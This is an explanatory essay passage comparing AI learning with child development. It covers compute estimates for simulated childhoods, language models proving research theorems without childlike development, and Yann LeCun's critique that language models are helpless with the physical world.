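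The number of operations would not fall. If each childhood took 10²³ operations, as a rough estimate for a child's brain suggests, a million childhoods would take 10²⁹, about a thousand times as many as training a leading language model takes. Simpler learners and shorter lives would need far fewer. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away, but the number of operations gives no particular reason to expect the delay to match the length of a childhood. The delay depends on how much computing is available, how good the simulations are and how soon someone finds a good starting design.

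### Mathematics without a childhood

By 2026, language models were proving new theorems in research mathematics. They typically learn first by predicting text and then from feedback on their answers. Unlike children, they do not learn to reach for objects before they learn algebra.

Their success refutes the idea that a machine must develop like a child before it can do advanced intellectual work. It also counts against dismissing language models broadly. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun called such models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Proving theorems is a large part of what people have meant by intelligence, and it evidently doesn't require learning about the physical world as a baby does.

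Proving a theorem doesn't test whether a system can keep track of a ball, so success in mathematics doesn't weaken LeCun's point about the physical world. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A computer can check many proofs quickly, so a model can get feedback on a huge number of attempts without waiting for physical events.

Language models may also benefit from childhood indirectly. The people who wrote their training text were once children, and they wrote about a world in which things stay where someone puts them. A model can learn a good deal about how objects behave from this text without ever having searched for a hidden toy. But it needs far more words than a child hears, so its success in mathematics doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a child.
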